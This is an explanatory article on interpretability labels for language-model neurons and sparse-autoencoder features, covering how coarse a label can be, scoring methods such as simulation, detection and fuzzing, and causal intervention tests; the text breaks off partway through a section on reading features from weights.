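# How coarse can an interpretability label be before it stops explaining anything?

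## What gets labelled, and the ways a label can be too coarse

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by looking at what happens inside it. Much of this work produces labels, which are short names, such as "plural nouns" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", that a person or a language model gives to one part of a network to describe what it represents or does. A label is coarse when it also fits inputs the part doesn't respond to, other parts of the network, or more than one possible mechanism. Some coarseness is harmless, since any name leaves something out. But a label can be so coarse that it no longer explains the part at all, and researchers disagree about where that point lies.

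### Neurons, features, probes and circuits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To do this, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a single hidden unit with one activation value per token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as firing on an input when that value is positive. Neurons are harder to label than they first appear, because many of them fire on several unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts.

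Researchers therefore look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, their approximation of an activation vector **x** is

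$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature. fᵢ(**x**) is zero or positive and gives the strength of that feature at the token, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the f values, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero. The three dictionaries in the study held about 1, 4 and 34 million features, but fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The sum only approximates the activations, accounting for at least 65% of their variance.

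One feature in the largest dictionary is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and in images, and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. When Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This technique is called steering, in which a researcher changes a feature's strength and watches how the output changes. Reading the texts that activate a feature shows when it is present, while steering gives evidence about what it causes.

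Researchers choose a concept probe's label before they train it. They collect texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and train a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the model's activations. The classifier is named after that property even if it has learned to detect something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes "truth" probes trained on contexts where the model is expected to answer truthfully. In every training example, the true answer was also the answer the task prescribed, so the label "prescribed answer" fit the data as well as "truth" did.

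A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly active features, and its arrows show how much each one contributed to others and to the output. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to increase the activation of "say Austin".

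Each of those names stands for a supernode, a group of features that the researchers merged under one label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, gives a simple example of merging. The model had to complete an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different letter cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, and all three features fed the same later nodes, so the researchers treated them as one.

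### Why the names matter

Feature dictionaries can be too large for anyone to inspect by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Language models now write most labels, usually from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) extends the automation to circuits, using a language model to name and group the nodes.

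Researchers who use these labels know how loose they are. Lindsey and colleagues call the brief labels in their graphs "very rough interpretations", and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, offers its labels as short anchors for the reader, not as definitive names. This caution is fair, but it does not remove the difficulty, because a reader who learns that a model went from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" follows the argument through the names, and few readers will check the example texts behind each one.

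### A feature for "stop"

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write explanations for GPT-2's neurons. The paper credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later wrote that the neuron activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but that an explanation covering every "stop" still scores highly. EleutherAI described the example as a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and used it to distinguish two ways a label can go wrong.

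Let A be the set of texts that activate the feature and L the set of texts that the label covers. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}$$

A label's precision is the share of the texts it covers that activate the feature, and its recall is the share of the activating texts that it covers. Suppose 1,000 texts in a collection contain the word "stop", which follows "don't" in 60 of them and "won't" in 40. Another 3,000 texts are about stopping but use other words. Four labels for the feature would score as follows.

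| Label | Texts covered | Of these, activating | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stopping or ceasing" | 4,000 | 100 | 2.5% | 100% |
| "the word *stop*" | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% |

The top two labels are too broad and the last is too narrow. Recall alone cannot distinguish the broad labels from the correct one, because all three score 100%.

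Real labels vary in a similar way. On Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, one feature of GPT-2 Small has two machine-written labels, one for instances of the word "stop" in various contexts and the other for phrases about stopping or cessation. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal language for labels that makes such differences in breadth explicit. Its labels can refer to an exact string ("stop"), a word with all its variants ("stops", "stopped"), or a field of meaning ("halt", "cease"), and modifiers can narrow any of these to a subject area or a place in a sequence. In this language, a label for the "stop" feature needs an exact string plus a condition on the word before it.

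A label's precision is harder to measure than its recall. Templeton and colleagues scored how well a concept matched the text on which its feature was active. They called this specificity, and it is close to recall. They had more difficulty measuring the reverse, how reliably the feature activates on text that fits the label. That requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept, and a feature may represent something narrower than its examples show.

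### Too many inputs, too many parts, or no stated role

Low precision means that a label covers too many inputs. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature, which was about the programming language Dart, particularly items such as the package Flutter. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a hypothetical feature to show how easy this error is to make. The feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the label will probably omit "Hello", and a test on the same data will still give it a perfect score. The paper also reports an informal check in which language models turned the labels of some of its features into exact search patterns, whose matches were compared with the real activations.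 Roughly half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Correcting a label sometimes means broadening it, because the feature itself is broad. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so "Python typos" would have been too narrow and "typos" too broad. "Typos in code" fitted until the researchers found that division by zero and invalid inputs to a function also activated the feature. They settled on "errors in code".

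Even an accurate label may fit many different parts of a model. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) re-examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, at 18 sites in two language models. The experts noted differences between these features that the shared label omits. For example, one is active in algebra and another in several languages. So saying that a model used a "plural nouns" feature doesn't identify which one it used.

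People can miss this sort of problem when they look at features one at a time. In *DECODE* (2026), an expert compared two features. One was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". The comparison suggested that the first feature covered every "sta" word except "state", an arbitrary boundary that was not apparent from either feature's explanation.

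A label can also name a topic but leave open what the part does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the output moved towards war. Together, these observations suggest a feature for "war" in the sense of a trade war or a bidding war, which the label "business competition" misses.

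This gap between topic and role follows from how an SAE is built. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that one set of weights determines when a feature is active and another determines what it adds to the model's activations. Either side may be easy to interpret while the other is not. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but the tokens it promoted most were "her", "she" and "herself". In the Dallas graph, "capital" and "say a capital" are separate supernodes, a distinction that the single label "capital" would have blurred. The "capital" features promote the "say a capital" features, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latter, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

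These faults are independent, so a label can pass one test and fail another. "*Stop* after *don't* or *won't*" has perfect precision and recall in the table above, but it would fit any other feature active in the same places equally well, and it doesn't indicate which next words the feature makes more likely. "Promotes gendered pronouns" is informative about the output but of little use for finding the texts on which the feature is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) accordingly tests an explanation in two ways. An observational test checks whether the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in the explanation, and an intervention test checks whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles that concept.

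The code-error feature is active on many kinds of bug, and changing its value affected the model's behaviour as expected. When Templeton and colleagues raised it on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they set it far below zero on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. But they suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of code error. If so, "errors in code" describes this feature well but doesn't distinguish it from the others.

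Each of these faults matters more or less depending on what the reader needs to predict from the label. That might be when the part will be active, how altering it will change the output, or only as much of either as the task requires.

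## The view that a good label predicts when a feature is active

Most automated interpretation treats a label as a prediction of when a feature will be active. The label "plural nouns", for example, is a hypothesis that the feature is active on plural nouns and inactive on everything else. Anyone can test this hypothesis on text that wasn't used to write the label, without first working out what the feature is for. The test needs only a judge, usually another language model, that reads the label and guesses where the feature will be active.

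The approach suits SAE features because each one is zero on almost all text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues reason that a yes-or-no guess can therefore capture most of a feature's variance, as long as each "yes" stands for the feature's average nonzero value. They want a label to work as a binary classifier that separates activating from non-activating text. Researchers can use the classifier's score to find features with no simple description, to help train better label-writing models and to compare how easy different SAEs are to interpret.

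### The first pipeline, on GPT-2's neurons

Bills and colleagues applied this idea in May 2023 to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in the lecture notes *Automated Interpretability*, the method works as follows:

1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 the tokens of these texts with their activations, and have it write a short explanation.
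3. Give only the explanation to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation at each token of a test text.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The comparison in the last step is the simulation score. If aₜ is the real activation at token t and sₜ is the simulated one, the score is their correlation:

$$\text{simulation score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

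The score depends mostly on the strongest activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 misses the weak activation but still scores 0.97, while one that predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2 gets the weak activation exactly right, misses the strong one and scores 0.

A label's score also depends on the test texts. Neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts.

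They tried a more direct test too, called ablation scoring, in which they replaced the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,s)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, m(x, s) is its output with the simulated activations, and m(x, μ) is its output with the neuron fixed at its average. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means the replacement changed nothing, and 0 means it did no better than fixing the neuron at its average. This test took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

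The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores were sharply lower for larger models.

The neurons themselves may have been part of the problem. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions (combinations of neurons) that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the procedure selected them for high scores. Still, it shows that the same labelling method can do much better when it has something simpler to describe, and SAEs are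 meant to provide simpler features.

Simulation is still the most common automatic score. Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that use it, and Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page offers the 2023 pipeline with newer models writing the labels.

### Cheaper scores for SAE features

Paulo and colleagues adapted the pipeline to SAEs. They first recorded each feature's activations over 10 million tokens of web text. Some features were left without a usable label because they never activated on this sample. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, these made up 15% of the total, but the share fell to 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

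Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a label for each feature from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. Using 60 excerpts, or asking the model to reason step by step, did not improve the labels. The short excerpts are a known weakness, because 32 tokens will not show the pattern of a feature that tracks something over several paragraphs.

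To score a label, they used 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. They took equal numbers of activating texts from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. The three main scores differ in what the judge does with these texts.

**Detection.** The judge reads the label and five texts at a time, and decides whether each text as a whole activates the feature. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, its accuracy is

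$$\text{detection score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts accepted}}{\text{activating texts}} + \frac{\text{non-activating texts rejected}}{\text{non-activating texts}}\right)$$

The first fraction estimates the label's recall. The second is called specificity in statistics, but it differs from the specificity score of Templeton and colleagues. Guessing gives 0.5.

**Fuzzing.** The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether all the marked tokens fit the label. In EleutherAI's first version, the negative examples were activating texts with randomly chosen inactive tokens marked. This tests whether the label picks out the right words, rather than the right kind of text as in detection. The score is again the share of correct answers.

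**Embedding.** A small model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each text into vectors. If e(·) is the vector and x⁺ and x⁻ are a random activating and a random non-activating text, then

$$\text{embedding score} = P\big(\cos(e(\text{label}),e(x^+)) > \cos(e(\text{label}),e(x^-))\big)$$

This is the probability that the activating text is closer to the label than the other text is, and 0.5 is again chance level. A fourth score, surprisal, ranks texts by how much the label helps a language model predict them.

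These scores can disagree in informative ways. One label described verbs that link a subject to additional information in a formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised marked words such as "is" and "is needed", but only 0.43 on detection, because the label was too vague about the surrounding text. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation required predicting which parts of an address were active. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

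Low cost is a large part of the appeal. For 100,000 features with 100 test texts each, they estimated $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $50 for embedding, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation with the same judge. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which had people check labels on neurons in image models, budgeted about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and label, enough to buy detection scores for about 370 features at the estimated rate.

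The scores that take little compute also agree fairly well with human ratings. Raters judged how well 81 labels fitted about 700 texts, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full description. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.32 for embedding. Embedding is therefore better for roughly sorting labels than for judging a single one.

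### What the published scores compare

The median scores below come from Paulo and colleagues, and all use the same kind of judge.

| What the labels describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B SAE features, with random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| An SAE with random, untrained weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons (the 32 most active per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B SAE, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
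| Gemma 2 9B SAE, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SAE, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

In the first two rows, an untrained SAE scores close to chance, well below a trained one. If a language model could invent a plausible label for anything and another language model would accept it, the untrained SAE should score nearly as well as the trained one. SAE features also score higher than neurons, and larger dictionaries score higher than smaller ones, as expected if SAEs find more specific units.

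On 100 features that a person also labelled, the human labels scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while Llama's scored 0.76 and 0.74. The human labels did better on simulation, at 0.36 compared with 0.29. So the language model isn't obviously what limits the scores. But with a median near 0.75, a judge using a typical label is wrong about a quarter of the time, on a test where guessing would be wrong half the time.

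### How the examples set a label's breadth

A label writer can only generalise from the texts it sees. A label tends to be broader and to cover more of what the feature does when those texts come from every strength of activation, rather than only from the top-activating examples.

For one Gemma feature, the model wrote a narrow label from the top examples and a broader one from examples across the whole range. The narrow label described buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The broader one also covered zones and cushions, the words "buff" and "buffs", and the television character Buffy. It scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow label. The feature apparently responds partly to spelling, which its strongest examples didn't show.

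The result was the opposite for another feature. The top examples were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the label written from them scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given examples from the whole range, the model produced a vague description of words near prepositions, articles and expressions of quantity. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above chance.

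Across more than 500 features, labels from all deciles had slightly higher median scores than labels from top examples on fuzzing (0.77 versus 0.73) and detection (0.74 versus 0.72). The top-example labels had higher specificity but lower recall, and their embedding score was slightly higher (0.70 versus 0.68).

Part of this advantage comes from how the test is built. EleutherAI observed that labels should score higher when they are written from examples that resemble the test examples, and these tests drew evenly on all activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues add that testing only on top-activating texts would have hidden the narrow labels' failures. Whether the broader label is better therefore depends on how much the weaker activations matter.

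### Do weak activations matter?

Labels are least accurate for weak activations. In EleutherAI's tests on Gemma 2 9B, overall accuracy was 76% but could fall below 40% for weakly active features. When a judge had to identify the features active on the last token of a text, it found 42% of them using labels written from examples of all activation strengths, compared with 34% using labels written from only the strongest examples.

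The labels may be incomplete, or weak activations may be partly noise, so that no good label would cover them. EleutherAI's first post leaned towards noise, suggesting that weak activations are less related to the "true" feature, especially in smaller dictionaries. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is evidence against this, since its weak activations on other San Francisco landmarks are clearly related to its main meaning.

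Evidence is mixed on how much weak activations affect the model. EleutherAI replaced one layer's activations in Gemma with an SAE's reconstruction and kept only the most active features at each token. With the top 20%, the model's output differed from the original by the same order of magnitude as with all of them. When the researchers kept features at random instead, they needed most of them to get a similar result. Predicting the strong activations correctly may therefore be enough for many purposes.

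*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), however, found that a neuron's effect on the output of an image model was spread quite evenly over all inputs, not concentrated in its top activations. It proposed labels that are weighted sums of concepts, such as some amount of "dog" plus some amount of "pet". The two experiments measured different things, since EleutherAI dropped the features that were weakest at a given token, whereas the image study followed single neurons across many inputs. SAE features are also supposed to be simpler than neurons, so it isn't clear how far the image result applies to them.

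### Rewriting a layer from its labels

If labels predicted activations, they could replace part of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Their transcoder replaced part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active at each token.

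The researchers had Llama 3 8B rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each feature should be active, given its label and the text. They rescaled these ratings to match the feature's usual range of activations, substituted them for the real values, and measured how well Pythia predicted the next token. Pythia did about as badly as when they set that part of the layer's output to zero, and even worse without the rescaling.

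The main cause was false alarms. The labels had a specificity of about 80%, and even at 99%, about 320 features would have looked active at each token, ten times the true number. False alarms are a bigger problem in larger dictionaries. EleutherAI worked with 131,000 Gemma features, of which about 50 were active at a time, so a judge that correctly rejected 90% of the inactive ones would still accept 13,000 by mistake. EleutherAI estimated that labels would need a specificity of at least 99.9%. The judge also predicted strength poorly. Even when it was told that a feature was active, its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real values.

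This result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rewrite a model in plain language, but less of one for ordinary uses of labels, which rarely require a prediction for every feature at every token. Scores that take little compute were still useful. Labels with higher detection scores had higher recall and specificity in the rewriting test, and in the Gemma experiment, giving the judge each label's fuzzing score raised the share of active features it found from 42% to 58%.

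### Imperfect labels and better tests

People who hold this view concede most of these failures. They first argue that an imperfect label still narrows a search. EleutherAI proposes using labels that are cheap to generate to find the relevant features, then studying those features with slower, more careful methods.

By its own figures, the judge picked about 9,000 of the 131,000 features when it accepted every one it rated more likely active than not. These included about 20 of the roughly 50 features that were really active, or 40%. Active features were therefore about six times as common among the judge's picks as in the whole dictionary. A researcher who read only those picks would have far less to read but would miss more than half of the active features. Labels are therefore more useful for finding some relevant features than for showing that none exist.

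The second defence is that researchers can build better tests on the same principle. Bills and colleagues raised their scores by having GPT-4 think up possible counterexamples and revise its explanations after seeing the neuron's activations on them. EleutherAI tried generation scoring, in which a model writes ten texts to fit a label and the score is the number that activate the feature. Many labels failed because they left out necessary context or the model wrote poor examples. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) looked for non-activating texts that closely resemble the activating ones. Such texts are more likely than random ones to expose an over-broad label.

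Newer systems run such tests while writing the label. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several language-model agents refine broad explanations drawn from strongly activating texts. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing labels and test them on prompts designed to tell them apart. On Gemma 2 models, this produced better labels than writing them in a single step. Boggust and colleagues changed the form of the label, and their structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent.

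Better tests of this kind would also help with another problem that Bills and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and may fail on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found high error rates even among the most confident of these explanations. A label that predicts every activation of a part of the model may still not show what that part does. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or might count sentences.

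## The view that a label must say what a feature does to the output

Many researchers want a label to describe how a part affects the model's output, as well as when the part is active. They argue that a model can encode a concept in some part without using it there. A thermometer in the hall encodes the temperature of a house, but if the heating depends on a different thermometer, warming the one in the hall doesn't affect the heating. Similarly, a neuron labelled "years" may be active on every mention of a year while the model relies on other neurons to work with dates.

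### Two tests of GPT-2's neuron labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues made this argument in 2023 in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They ran an observational test and an intervention test on the explanations GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL's neurons in the study by Bills and colleagues.

For the observational test, they treated an explanation as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for example, stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with phrases such as "the year before 2002". If S is this set and a(q) is the neuron's activation on a string q, the explanation claims that

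$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S \qquad \text{for every } q \text{ in the test set}$$

The researchers sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in the original study. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, whereas the original paper reported just over 1,000. To test whether each neuron activated on text that fitted its explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 fitting words or phrases and put each one in a sentence. To find activations that the explanation missed, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, then had GPT-3.5 decide whether each string fitted the explanation.

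The mean precision was 0.64 and the mean recall was 0.50. So on average, about a third of the strings that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the strings that activated it did not fit. The F1 score combines the two measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The mean was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

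The F1 score and the original score had a correlation of about −0.1. All 300 explanations had original scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes any correlation harder to detect. But a high original score did not guarantee an accurate explanation, partly because a small random sample of text rarely contains the strings on which a broad explanation fails.

The wording of the explanations also made them coarser. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and an explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language.

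### Swapping one activation for another

The intervention test used interchange interventions, in which a researcher replaces a part's activation with the value it takes on a different input. For a neuron labelled "years", the test works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value.
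3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year to the output, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not control the year in this task.

In general, let M(s) be the model's run on a source input s, let z be the activation of neuron a in that run, and let τ extract the relevant behaviour from a run. The explanation passes if, for every base input b,

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

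Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs that give the expected result. The model must already solve the task, so that a failure reflects the explanation and not the model's ability.

The researchers grouped explanations into four common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which together covered about 27% of all neurons. They designed two tasks for each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense or naming a country's capital. They then ranked the neurons by how well the concept's explanation scored for each, and swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. For comparison, they also swapped the activations of neurons chosen at random and of neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens in the test inputs.

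On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, so the explanations would not have helped a researcher decide which weights to edit. Numbers were the only exception, and even there the explanations did much worse than ranking neurons by activation.

When neurons in the first layer were ranked by how well their activations tracked the relevant tokens, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This ranking also relied only on when neurons were active, so activations can help locate the neurons a model uses. The ranking was fitted to the test inputs, which gave it an advantage, but its success suggests that much of the fault lay with GPT-4's explanations rather than with evidence from inputs in general.

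Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, and concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for studying causal effects. The result is weak evidence that a neuron was unused, because other neurons may carry the same information and preserve the answer, and a different task might have revealed an effect.

Later results are more favourable to neurons, at least in newer models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. In a version of the Dallas task, small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the output.

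Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than GPT-2 XL. They described each neuron mainly by its role in the model's computation, tracing which neurons drive it and which use its output. Using these descriptions, a judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Distinguishing passages from random text is easier than the 2023 test, which sampled strings that fitted the explanation. But the 73% figure measures an effect on the model, which suggests that at least some short descriptions of neurons capture something the model uses.

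### Writing labels from effects

A more direct remedy is to write the label from the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two methods that do this against the usual one, which uses top-activating examples.

Their first method, VocabProj, needs no text at all. A language model ends with a matrix W_U, which converts its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. VocabProj applies the matrix directly to a feature's direction **d**:

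$$\mathbf{w} = W_U \,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before this step. The 50 highest and 50 lowest entries of **w** show which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses most, and GPT-4o mini writes a label from those tokens. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random texts, raises the feature to a high value and records which logits change most on average. TokenChange measures the feature's effect, whereas VocabProj predicts it from the weights.

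The researchers tested all the labels in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplified either the labelled feature or one of two random features. A judge given only the label and the three sets of continuations had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

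These tests covered about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. Labels based on top-activating examples did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test, in some cases by 15% to 30%. Labels that combined the sources usually did best. For Gemma 2 2B, they beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

Even the best labels left much of the output unexplained. Labels for features from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, passed the output test about 66% of the time at best. Labels for features of a single layer's output reached only 45% to 50%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each layer changes the running total only gradually, which would make single-layer features harder to steer. They also call the output test fairly noisy. *Beyond Top Activations* evaluated input-based labels and left rigorous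 tests of output-based labels to future work because those tests need a different method.

A label written from effects is not always more specific. The researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma features, using labels that had passed both tests:

| How the input and output labels compared | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects of the feature, which fit together | 23% |
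| Output label broader than the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature's input label was references to political events and milestones, while its output label was units of time such as days, weeks and months. Neither label would suggest the other, but the pairing is plausible because political reporting contains many dates. But for almost a quarter of the features, replacing the input label with the output label would have made the description coarser.

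Output labels can also help researchers find prompts that activate "dead" features, which never activate on a sample of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in single layers' outputs. Most successful prompts were the beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token. Such a prompt shows that the feature can activate, but gives little evidence of when it does so in ordinary text.

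Both methods describe effects only as lists of tokens, so they may fail for a feature that tracks a word's position or anything else hard to express in words. VocabProj was also less accurate in early layers, whose results pass through many later layers before affecting the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features separate input and output scores in *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*. They found that features rarely score high on both, according to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on interventions. If so, choosing the features with the highest input scores could exclude many that have clear effects on the output.

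### Reading a feature from its weights

Liu and Deng used the weights as their main evidence. They calculated which tokens' embeddings (the vectors the model starts from) match the direction that switches a feature on, and which tokens the feature promotes at the output. They needed no texts or explainer model for either calculation.

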